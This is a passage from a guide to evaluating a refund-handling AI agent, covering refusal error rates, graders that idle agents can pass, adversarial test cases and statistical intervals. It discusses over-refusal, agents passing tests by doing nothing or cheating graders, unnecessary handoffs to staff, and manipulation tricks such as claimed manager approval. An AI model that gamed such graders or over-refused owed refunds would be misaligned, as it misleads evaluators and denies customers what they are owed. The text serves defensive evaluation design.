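The harm done by the developer's new line depends on what share of requests the system should refuse. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests and should refuse 2% of them. That is 200 requests to refuse and 9,800 to act on.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 160 | 186 | +26 |
| Good requests refused | 980 | 2,548 | +1,568 |

For each additional bad request it stops, the agent refuses about 60 more customers who are owed their money. The share of its refusals that are correct falls from 14% to 7%.

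The change looks less harmful if a higher proportion of requests are bad. The shop's 400 random sessions included at least 25 correct refusals, so its proportion is probably 6% or more. At 7%, the new line would stop 91 more bad requests and refuse 1,488 more good ones, which is about 16 good requests refused for each bad one stopped.

These totals assume that the agent errs as often in ordinary traffic as it does on the test cases, which is probably false. Only 7% of the shop's random traces contained a failure of any kind, so the agent is unlikely to have been refusing 10% of all good requests. The shop can estimate the real false alarm rate from a random sample, because most requests are good. But at a 2% base rate, 400 random sessions would contain only about 8 requests that deserve a refusal, too few to estimate the hit rate well. For that, the shop has to rely on its test cases and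 accept that they may be harder than ordinary requests.

Cases where the agent should refuse are rare, which is the main reason to include as many of them as cases where it should act. In a set of 170 cases with real-world proportions, only three or four would call for refusal, so an agent that paid everybody would pass about 98% of the set.

But an equal split poorly reflects what customers will experience. If wrong refusals and wrong payments were the only failures, the new line would lower the pass rate on the balanced set from 85% to 83.5%, which looks like a minor loss. Weighted by the real proportions at a 2% base rate, the pass rate would drop from 89.8% to 74.4%. The shop should build the set with equal numbers, report the two sides separately, and then weight the results by the real proportions.

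The two errors also differ in cost. Let r be the share of requests that should be refused, M the cost of a refund paid by mistake, and F the cost of refusing someone who is owed one. Then:

average cost per request = r × (1 − H) × M + (1 − r) × FA × F

With r at 2%, the new line saves money only if M is more than about 60 times F. For a $40 refund, turning away a customer who is owed the money would have to cost the shop less than about 66 cents. It surely costs more than that once she writes to complain and somebody has to answer.

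The same calculation can give a different result for other failures. Giving a stranger access to a customer's account might easily be 60 times worse than asking a genuine customer to prove her identity again. So the shop may want its agent to refuse readily when identity is in doubt, but not when the only question is a date. To check whether the agent does this, the shop should calculate H and FA separately for each failure type, even though each type will have few cases.

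### What AI companies report

AI companies make similar choices and describe some of them in system cards, the documents that report how they tested a new model. Claude Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Because the model had become more capable at cybersecurity, Anthropic gave the classifiers a wider safety margin, knowing that they would also block some harmless requests. The classifiers still have fewer false positives than Claude Fable 5's did at launch.

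Other cards show both error rates changing at once. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. This could be another case of a threshold moving, but we would need the actual rates to tell. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to most harmful requests and also had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

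OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses harmless ones less often. This is better evidence of improved discrimination, because d′ must rise when the hit rate (H) goes up and the false-alarm rate (FA) goes down.

According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals were concentrated in areas such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. These rates aren't comparable with XSTest's, since XSTest consists of prompts written to cause false refusals. They also don't suggest that an agent built on one of these models will rarely refuse a valid refund, because it could do so for unrelated reasons, such as misreading a date.

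OpenAI ran its safety tests without the safeguards its products add around the model. This makes sense for studying the model, but users encounter the whole system. If the shop puts a fraud filter in front of its agent, it should test with the filter on, because a customer the filter blocks has still been refused.

### Graders that an idle agent can pass

An agent can often pass a should-refuse case by doing nothing, a weakness that should-do cases mostly lack. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), Sierra's customer-service test, had this problem. It graded agents by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the state it should have been in. Some tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the right final state is an unchanged database.

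Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned an empty response to every task. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. A second trivial agent, which printed the whole database in reply to every task, passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because some tasks only check that the reply contains certain text. Zhu and colleagues found a related fault in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. Its language-model judge accepted an empty reply for tasks with no valid answer.

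The shop's set has the same weakness. The headphones case passes if the payment system holds no refund at the end, so a crashed agent would pass it. If all 85 should-refuse cases used this rule, the crashed agent would score 50%. An outage during a test run could look like progress because the hit rate would jump to 100%, though anyone who checked the should-do cases would see that something was wrong.

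Stricter rules help, such as requiring the agent to open the right order and to tell the customer that it is refusing the refund. Code can check the first requirement in the log of tool calls, and a judge can check the second. Cases about other people's accounts need a different rule, because there the agent should refuse without opening the order.

Even with these rules, an agent that opened each order and then politely refused would pass most of the should-refuse cases. The pairs protect against this. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a trivial agent's score next to the real results. The shop could run three such agents: one that stays silent, one that always refuses and one that always does what the customer asks. All three should fail all 60 pairs. If one gets a pair right, the shop should check both cases for a mistake.

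### Answers that neither comply nor refuse

Many replies fall between doing what the user asked and refusing. Röttger and colleagues used a category called partial refusal, which included replies that objected to "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to do it. Kim and Kim call such half-refusals and overcautious answers "pseudo-compliance" and grade them separately from genuine compliance.

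For refunds, code can grade many of these cases by checking whether the customer got her money. If the agent refunds the lamp but lectures her about returning too many things, the case passes and the lecture goes into the notes on tone. If the agent says it can't give a refund and then pays one, the payment check alone would pass the case, even though the customer now believes she was refused. The shop may want a judge to compare what the agent said with what it did.

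Clarifying questions can distort the results more. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted them as non-refusals but noted that other evaluations often count them as refusals. The choice matters because questions made up 47% of responses under prompts that encouraged them and 32% under the others. An agent that answered every request with a question would have an H and an FA of 0% by one method and 100% by the other.

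The shop can avoid the choice by letting the conversation continue. The lamp case already includes a fixed reply to the agent's first question, and most other cases can have one too. The grader then looks at what the agent finally did. It can also count the questions, since a customer who has given her order number and email address shouldn't have to answer four more. Handing the conversation to a person is different because it ends the agent's part. On a should-do case, the shop should count an unnecessary handoff as a refusal. Otherwise an agent could avoid every false refusal by passing all its work to the staff.

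Some requests call for partial help. Suppose the lamp customer also asks for a refund on the kettle, whose return window closed long ago. The agent should refund the lamp but not the kettle. This is a should-refuse case because part of the request is forbidden, but the rule must also check that the agent refunded the lamp. Otherwise, an agent that refused everything would pass. In the twin, the kettle arrived recently, so the agent should refund both.

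OpenAI's main safety measure for GPT-6 Astra, the safe completion rate, similarly allows for partial help. It is based on whether the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies, whether or not the model refused. A model can score well by answering the harmless part of a request or suggesting a safer alternative. It could also score well by refusing everything, so the measure needs to be paired with a test of over-refusal. OpenAI provides one, which also covers excessive or judgmental caveats.

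These in-between categories are harder to grade. In the XSTest study, two annotators sorted replies into three categories and agreed on at least 93.8% of them for every model. Gupta and Tanwisuth had a language-model judge choose among six categories, and in a check of 105 responses, a human rater agreed with only 69% of the final labels. Most of the disagreements involved safe but limited help. The shop should rely on the payment records wherever it can and keep its list of reply types short.

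Finally, the agent may not know the answer. Suppose a customer asks when her refund will arrive and the database has no date for it. If the case expects a particular date, a guess will sometimes pass, but "I don't know" never will. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes this argument about AI benchmarks generally. It proposes telling the model how confident it must be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

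The shop doesn't need a scoring system like this if it writes the right answer into the case. When the date is missing, the case counts as should-refuse, and the agent passes only if it says it doesn't know and offers to find out. The twin adds the date to the database, and the agent passes only if it gives the date. The controls in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* similarly replace something the model can't know about with something it can. The paper also separates refusals for lack of knowledge from refusals on safety grounds. The shop should record this difference too, because an agent that lacks a delivery date needs better data, while one that wrongly thinks it may not share the date needs a clearer policy.

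## Sorting cases into easy, hard and adversarial tiers

The shop's 170 cases are split evenly between requests the agent should grant and requests it should refuse, but they vary greatly in difficulty. The current agent passes some cases in every trial and has never passed the desk lamp case. If a new version learns to handle ten difficult refunds but starts failing ten simple ones, the average stays the same, and the shop may not notice that the agent has lost a basic ability.

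AI updates do cause losses like this. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of small open-weight models. They call an answer that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and each newer version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling didn't cause these flips. The flips also weren't limited to problems the old model had been least sure of, so watching the borderline cases isn't enough. Larger models may lose fewer answers, but a shop that upgrades its model should still check for flips.

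Tiers make such losses visible because each one has its own pass rate.

| Tier | Rule for entry | Expected score | If the score drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The unchanged agent passes at least 9 trials in 10 | Close to 100% | Hold the release and find out what broke |
| Hard | The agent passes 8 or fewer, and a reference solution passes | Low at first, then rising | Read the failures, but weigh them against gains elsewhere |
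| Adversarial | Someone wrote the case to imitate an attempt at manipulation, or an honest request that resembles one | Close to 100% on both sides | Read every new failure, and hold the release if the agent gives away money or data |

Some teams already work roughly this way. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners. Teams building tools such as database-query assistants often sorted their tests into easy, medium and hard, partly to check that simple cases stayed reliable. They tested harmful and off-topic requests separately. Five interviews are too few to show how common the practice is, but the reasons for it also apply to a refund agent.

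Difficulty and harm are separate properties of a case. A case in which the agent often skips the identity check belongs in the hard tier, but the shop may also refuse to release any version that fails it. The shop should record that requirement in a separate label.

### Ways to measure difficulty

Expert judgement is the quickest measure of difficulty, since the refund expert could label all 170 cases in an afternoon. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) calls difficulty for a human expert a reasonable starting point, but adds that tasks people find straightforward, such as navigating an interactive text menu, can completely stall an agent. The refund expert would surely call the lamp case easy, because it only requires counting 27 days from the right date.

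The mismatch also appears in large datasets. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six public datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. These estimates mostly had weak or no correlation with human measures such as school grade, number of reasoning steps and expert ratings. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length in a set of mathematics problems. But in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models (−0.28).

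The time a person needs is more objective than a rating. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compared human time with agents' scores on 108 long computer tasks. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents. But of those that would take under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. One reason is that an agent working from occasional screenshots clicks where a moving pop-up used to be, while a person can easily close it. The cut-offs for "easy" and "hard" were illustrative, and the best agent fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, so few tasks of any length could count as easy.

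Time can also make a task look harder than it is, since people may be slow at repetitive data entry, as *OS-Omni* (2026) notes. Someone also has to time the tasks, because estimates can be off. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts estimated that a sample of 96 professional tasks would take 1.70 hours on average, but other experts who did them from scratch took 1.37. Time is of little use for the shop anyway, because a clerk can settle nearly every refund in a few minutes.

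The pass rate over repeated trials measures how well the shop's own agent handles a case, but it applies only to one model with one harness, and a low rate may mean that the case is faulty. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had passed without cheating. In 14 of them the reference solution failed, and in 8 most of the failures came from the infrastructure. Another 4 could be passed only by cheating the grader, and 21 had too little evidence that they could be solved. The remaining 78 seemed to be genuinely unsolved, but 53 of those had only one recorded run of the reference solution. The hard tier therefore requires a working reference solution as well as a low pass rate.

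A panel of systems gives a broader measure of difficulty than a single agent does. *RideWay* (2026) ran 24 models three times on each of 58 tasks, for 72 trials per task, and task pass rates ranged from 12.5% to 87.5%. On the hardest task, six models passed at least once, but only one passed all three times. A panel doesn't measure difficulty for humans any better than a single agent does. In *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that all three human judgments had missed, and the researchers couldn't find a single reason why.

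The shop should sort its cases by running its current agent on each one several times, because the easy tier is meant to protect what that agent already does. That tier would be unfair to a competitor's model, since the current agent's passes determined which cases went in. The captured failures are biased the other way, against the current agent. For comparing suppliers, it is better to sort cases by a panel's pass rate.

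The expert's labels are still worth recording. Cases that the expert considers trivial but the agent keeps failing are good ones to fix first, because customers will probably find those failures hardest to forgive.

### Item response theory and why small sets can't use it

A panel's average counts every pass equally, although a pass by a weak system is better evidence that a case is easy than a pass by a strong one. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, allows for this by estimating the systems' abilities and the cases' difficulties together. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a system passes a case is

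P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the case's difficulty and a is its discrimination. According to *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and discrimination is how sharply that chance changes with ability. Kordi and colleagues used a simpler version in which every case has the same discrimination.

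Suppose the shop tries a case with a difficulty of 0 on a weak agent with an ability of −1 and a strong one with an ability of 1. If a is 2, the weak agent passes 12% of the time and the strong one 88%, so a few trials will usually tell them apart. If a is 0.5, the pass rates are 38% and 62%, and telling the agents apart takes many more trials. If a is negative, the better agent passes less often, which is a good reason to check the answer key.

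With 200 cases, the shop would have to estimate 400 case parameters plus an ability for each system. If it has tested four versions of its agent, it has only four pass rates for each case, probably at similar levels of ability, and many different curves would fit them. Extra trials would make those pass rates more precise but wouldn't show how weaker or stronger agents perform. If all four versions always pass a case, the shop learns that the case is easy for them but almost nothing about its discrimination.

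Researchers who use the method have far more data. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) notes that estimating difficulty requires responses from many test takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes an analysis of more than 5,000 questions answered by 192 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the tools able to handle large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and case estimates if the set of models was small or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. A set of four versions of one agent would probably have both problems.

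Discrimination can be unstable even with more data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated it for the same mathematics problems in several languages and found an average rank correlation between languages of only about 0.10. This suggests that discrimination is not a property of the problem alone. A problem that separates strong models from weak ones well in German may not do so in Japanese.

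The resulting scores can also be hard to explain. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume about capability, points out that equally accurate models may get different ability scores, because failing a high-discrimination case counts differently from failing a low-discrimination one. A manager who hears that two agents each passed 150 of 200 cases will want to know why one scored higher. Plain pass rates by tier are easier to defend, and the shop has enough data to calculate them.

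### The shop's 200 cases

In the invented example, the shop runs the unchanged agent ten times on each of its 170 cases. A case is easy if the agent passes at least nine trials, and hard otherwise. The shop then adds 30 adversarial cases, 15 with requests the agent should grant and 15 with requests it should refuse.

| Source | Easy | Hard | Adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured failures | 16 | 44 | 0 | 60 |
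| Twins | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Ordinary sessions that went well | 44 | 6 | 0 | 50 |
| New adversarial cases | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 | 200 |

The set is still evenly split, now with 100 cases on each side. Sixteen of the captured failures count as easy because the agent passed them nine times out of ten on a rerun.

Ten trials don't sort borderline cases reliably. A case with a true pass rate of 85% has about a 54% chance of passing nine or more trials and entering the easy tier, while one with a true rate of 95% has about a 9% chance of missing it. Some cases in the easy tier are therefore there by luck, so the shop should measure the tier's baseline with fresh trials, as it does for the captured failures.

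### What makes a case adversarial

A case is adversarial if the message was written to trick the agent, for example into paying, even if the agent has never fallen for it. The headphones customer gave an honest account of her travels, so her case isn't adversarial, even if the agent always gives in to her. If the shop defined the tier by low pass rates, the tier would fill up with cases where the agent misread a date, and attacks would drop out of it as soon as the agent began to resist them.

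The 15 cases to refuse are forbidden requests made to look legitimate. The customer might claim that a manager has already approved an exception, or ask for someone else's order details as if this were routine. The cases should use different kinds of tricks, because 15 versions of one trick would mostly test one defence.

The 15 cases that the agent should grant are legitimate requests that look suspicious. One customer has changed her surname since placing the order. Another is in a hurry, writes from abroad and wants a refund on the most expensive item in the shop. Both pass the identity check, and the policy entitles both to a refund. Without such cases, an agent could raise its adversarial score by refusing anyone who seems unusual. The shop includes them for this reason, and here too it reports scores separately for requests to grant and requests to refuse.

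Even a perfect score on the forbidden requests would only show that the agent resists 15 known attempts. A real attacker can change the wording after each refusal and try again. If the agent has a 95% chance of resisting each new attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20). An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably do better.

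So the shop also needs people who try to break each new version before its release. Some of Lee and Kahng's interviewees hired outside vendors when they felt they lacked the expertise. Successful attacks can become cases in the next version of the dataset, but the adversarial score may then fall without any change in the agent. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* similarly notes that average scores become unreliable when the difficulty of questions is changed to attack a model better. The shop can compare two agents only if it runs both on the same attacks.

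### A better average that hides a loss

Suppose a developer fixes the lamp failure by telling the agent to count the 30 days from the delivery date. The shop then runs the old and new agents ten times on every case, with these hypothetical results.

| Tier | Cases | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 96% | 90% |
| Hard | 70 | 40% | 60% |
| Adversarial | 30 | 80% | 80% |
| All | 200 | 74% | 78% |

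The agent gained 20 points on the hard tier because it now handles many of the refunds it used to refuse, but it lost six points on the easy tier. Someone who saw only the bottom row, where the average has risen by four points, would approve the release.

When the expert reads the failures, she finds that the whole loss comes from six cases that the old agent always passed and the new one always fails. In all six, the customer picked up the order from a parcel locker, so the database has a collection date but no delivery date. The new agent looks for a delivery date, finds none and refuses the refund. The policy counts collection as delivery, and adding that to the prompt will probably fix the problem.

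A case that used to pass ten times out of ten doesn't fail ten times in a row by chance, so no statistical test is needed to see that something broke. The average would have hidden the failure until customers who use lockers complained. If ordinary requests suffered the same six-point loss, the shop's failure rate would rise from 7% to about 13%. This is only a rough estimate, because the easy tier isn't a random sample of traffic.

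### Should the pass rate be 70% or 100%?

hamel.dev's suggestion of about 70% and Anthropic's expectation of nearly 100% seem to conflict, but they fit different tiers. As with capability and regression suites, the lower figure suits the hard cases and the higher one the easy cases.

Item response theory helps explain why. In the two-parameter model, one trial contributes a² × P × (1 − P) to an estimate of an agent's ability, where a is the case's discrimination and P is the agent's chance of passing. This contribution is highest when P is 50%. At 95%, a trial contributes less than a quarter as much as at 70%, if discrimination is the same. A developer who wants to measure improvement therefore needs cases that the agent sometimes fails. The pass rate need not be 70%, and the shop's hard tier is just as useful at 40%.

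The easy tier is best at revealing new problems when the agent normally passes nearly all of its cases. If the agent usually failed 30% of them, the six parcel-locker failures would have been much harder to spot.

Neither piece of advice gives a good target for the whole set. The old agent's average of 74% is close to the figure suggested on hamel.dev, but the shop could lower it to 70% by deleting 31 easy cases or raise it to 80% by adding 75 more, without changing the agent. For the adversarial tier, 70% would be a bad goal because it could mean almost a third of attempted thefts succeed.

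### Making new hard cases

As the agent improves, the shop will need harder cases than its traffic supplies. It can work out what made a known failure difficult and build new cases with the same feature. This is better than asking a language model for "difficult refund requests", because many of the results would probably be strange or impossible to answer.

In *STRESSEVAL*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated this. They collected 449 wrong answers that GPT-5.2 gave to questions about texts, tables and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). For each one, a language model filled in a "difficulty card" that mainly recorded the step at which the reasoning failed and the feature of the input that triggered the failure. In one example, the question was which of several plans is cheapest per month. The table mixed monthly and yearly prices, and the answering model compared them without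 converting.

The system then wrote new questions from the cards in one of two ways:

- **If the model had reasoned badly,** it invented a new set of data with fictional names, planted the same trap, and wrote a question whose answer followed from the data.
- **If the model had lacked a fact,** it kept the original source and wrote a new question that depended on the same missing fact.

Two language-model reviewers rejected questions that were unanswerable or inconsistent, or that lacked the intended difficulty. This left 1,929 cases. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of ten models, answered 46.4% of them correctly.

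Three people checked a sample of 50 cases and judged 98.5% answerable in the intended way, 99.7% unambiguous and 93.8% faithful to the difficulty card. If the sample is representative, about 120 of the 1,929 cases are hard for an unintended reason or not hard at all. That may be acceptable in a large benchmark, but the shop's experts should check every case they add.

The card seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues left out the error analysis, only 48% of the new cases had the intended difficulty, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the text questions rose from 14.8% to 68.9%.

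In the lamp case, the agent failed to choose the right date to count from, and the trigger was a long gap between order and delivery. The shop could write a new case in which the customer orders a lamp and a bulb together, and the lamp arrives a week after the bulb. The agent then has to choose among an order date and two delivery dates. Before the shop accepts the case, both experts have to agree that the policy settles which date counts, and a reference solution has to pass. The shop has less use for the cases about missing facts, because the set already tests whether its agent says so when it lacks a fact.

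You can also make a case harder by keeping the request the same and changing what surrounds it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) did this with web tasks. It had people attempt both the original and altered versions, and compared how much longer they took with how far the agents' scores fell. An alteration that barely slows people down but causes many agent failures has probably exposed a weakness in the agent. If people fail too, the new version may be unclear or impossible. The shop could add a second, nearly identical lamp to the customer's order history and time a clerk on both versions.

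Slowing down the tools or cutting the time limit would also lower the pass rate, but the shop would learn little about how the agent handles refunds. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* argues that difficulty should come from the problem, and that limiting resources often makes a task unfairly difficult. The agent may then pass a task on one set of machines and fail it on an almost identical set.

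### When hard cases become easy

Hard cases become easier as models improve. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, rose from 30% to over 80% within a year, according to Anthropic. As scores approach a test's ceiling, even a large improvement in the model adds only a few points. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests allowed only one attempt at each coding task and didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work. The company then built new tests to measure those gains.

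*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, warns that cases selected using older models' answers may be worse at distinguishing between newer models.

Suppose the shop fixes the parcel-locker fault, and 24 of its hard cases now pass all ten trials. They meet the rule for the easy tier, and the shop should move them there so that it notices if they fail again. It should do this only when it issues a new version of the dataset, because the move changes the scores. If the agent passed 60% of the 70 hard cases, it passes only about 39% of the 46 that remain. A reader who didn't know about the move would think the agent had become much worse, although it hasn't changed. To compare an old agent with a new one, the shop has to run both on the same version.

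Cases should never move from the easy tier to the hard tier just because the agent has started failing them. If the shop had moved the six parcel-locker cases to the hard tier, the easy tier's pass rate would have gone back up to about 96%, but customers who use lockers would still be waiting for their money.

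## How many cases are needed and when a difference in scores is real

The parcel-locker failures were obvious without statistics, but most changes are harder to detect. If the shop agent passes 48 of 60 cases with the old prompt and 51 with a new one, the new prompt may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Two sources of noise

A pass rate depends partly on which cases the shop happened to collect and partly on how the agent happened to behave when it ran them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the two kinds of noise add up:

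variance of the score = (V_cases + V_trials / K) / n

Here n is the number of cases and K is the number of trials per case. V_cases measures how much the true pass rate varies from case to case. V_trials is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a case's true pass rate, so it is largest when the agent passes each case about half the time. Running more trials per case shrinks only the V_trials part, while adding cases shrinks both parts.

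Extra trials soon stop helping with the shop's 60 captured failures. If we treat their ten-trial results as the true pass rates, V_cases is 0.134 and V_trials is 0.107. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the score, is then 6.3 percentage points with one trial per case and 4.9 with ten. Even unlimited trials would not bring it below 4.7. Running 120 such cases once each would bring it down to 4.5 and take 120 conversations, compared with 600 for running the 60 cases ten times each.

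Ten trials are much more useful if the shop only wants to know how the agent does on these 60 cases. The choice of cases then adds no noise, and going from one trial to ten cuts the standard error from 4.2 points to 1.3. So extra trials can show whether a fix worked on the known failures, but the shop needs more cases to find out whether it works for similar customers.

The shop should average the trials for each case first, then calculate the standard error from the 60 averages, which gives 4.9 points. Treating the 600 trials as independent results would wrongly give 2.0 points.

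Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, to get steadier scores. A case that passed 60% of the time might then always pass, and one that passed 40% of the time might always fail, so some of the noise between trials becomes variation between cases. In his example, V_cases triples. The shop would also be testing a different agent from the one its customers use. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that some randomness usually remains anyway.

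### Cases that share an incident

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose a courier's faulty data feed gave several orders the wrong delivery date. An agent that handles one wrong date will probably handle the others, so these cases aren't independent, even though the customers bought different things and made different requests.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

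design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per incident and ρ is the correlation between results from the same incident. If the shop's 60 cases came from 20 incidents with three cases each, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2. The 60 cases would then be worth only 30 independent ones, and the interval around the score should be about 1.4 times as wide (√2). These figures are invented, but real effects can be larger. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test.

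Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the problem on school mathematics questions made from templates with changeable details. In sets of 100 questions, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when every question came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the questions came from only 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval was no wider with 10 templates, so it contained the true score only about half the time.

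Increasing the number of questions per template from 5 to 10 reduced the spread by only about 2%. Grouping had a much weaker effect on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project are otherwise quite different. Even there, 40 tasks from two projects were only about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

The shop should record which incident each case came from and add a case from a new incident before a fifth case from an old one. It can estimate ρ from earlier versions' results, which Qiu found more reliable than using a new run with only a few sources.

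Unlike most related cases, twins can have negatively correlated results, because an agent that ignores the deciding fact passes one twin and fails the other. Reporting should-do and should-refuse cases separately mostly avoids this problem, since each group then has only one twin from each pair.

### An interval around a pass rate

Suppose the agent passes 48 of 60 independent cases, with one trial each. The Wilson interval gives a range of true pass rates that fit this result:

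(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 60 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the middle of the range is 0.782 and the margin is 0.100, so the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. That is 41 to 53 passes out of 60, so Thursday's 51 would not be surprising even if the new prompt made no difference.

Many people use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 70% to 90% here. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known pass rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling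 the results, were also too narrow.

The simple formula is least reliable for pass rates near 0% or 100%, and the shop's easy tier should be near 100%. An agent with a true pass rate of 98% has about a 13% chance of passing all 100 cases in a 100-case test. If it does, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the agent could never fail.

Miller recommends the simple formula but also suggests that new evals have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for sets that large. For a golden dataset of 60 or 200 cases, the Wilson interval is the better choice, and standard statistics software includes it. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals for comparing two models or handling related cases, and they provide code for both.

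### What no errors can tell you

If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 cases with no errors, that is 9.5%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

The shop's adversarial tier has 30 cases, but the agent should refuse only 15 of them. If it refuses all 15, it could still comply with as many as 18% of similar requests. Bringing that figure below 1% would take 299 such cases without an error. Running the same 15 cases twenty times wouldn't lower that figure, because the agent would still have faced only 15 different tricks.

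### Comparing two versions

When two versions run the same cases, the shop should compare them case by case. A hard case tends to be hard for both, so much of the noise from the choice of cases cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that paired comparison can sometimes reveal differences several times smaller than unpaired comparison can.

Suppose a new version fixes 14 cases in the working set, which developers may read, and breaks 5. McNemar's test ignores the cases where the two versions agree and asks how surprising a 14–5 split would be if fixes and breaks were equally likely. It is the same as asking how often 19 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven:

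p = 2 × [C(19,0) + C(19,1) + … + C(19,5)] / 2^19 = 0.06

This is the exact form of the test. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it when fewer than 25 results change and an approximation otherwise.

The shop's result is promising, but its p-value is slightly above the customary 0.05. A smaller gain can be stronger evidence if it comes with fewer breaks. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 8 fixes and 1 break. The net gain is 7 cases, compared with the shop's 9, but p is 0.04.

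A one-sided test, which checks only whether the new version is better, would halve the shop's p-value to 0.03, but the shop can't switch to that test after seeing the result. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided test to check whether a cheaper version of a model has become less accurate. That is reasonable because the researchers are looking for a drop in accuracy from the start.

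Someone should read the 5 broken cases whatever the p-value is. The test counts them equally, but one might be a confusing case that the agent passes half the time, and in another the agent might have given a refund to a stranger. The second failure would be unacceptable even alongside 40 fixes and a tiny p-value.

Reading and rerunning can also show which breaks are real. With one trial per case, the verdicts on about 13 of the 60 captured failures would change from one run to the next even if the agent stayed the same. Ten trials of each version on the 5 broken cases might show that three are as erratic as before, while in the other two the agent now uses the wrong date every time. A developer can fix that fault without waiting for a statistically significant result.

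### Sample size and detectable difference

Before running a comparison, the shop can work out how large a difference it is likely to detect. Miller's formula is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + V_A/K + V_B/K) / n)

Here ω² is the variance across cases of the true difference between the versions, V_A and V_B are the two versions' trial noise, and K is the number of trials of each version per case. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The table assumes that pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and that the two versions' rates have a correlation of 0.5.

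| Independent cases | Detectable difference, 1 trial each | Detectable difference, 10 trials each |
|---|---|---|
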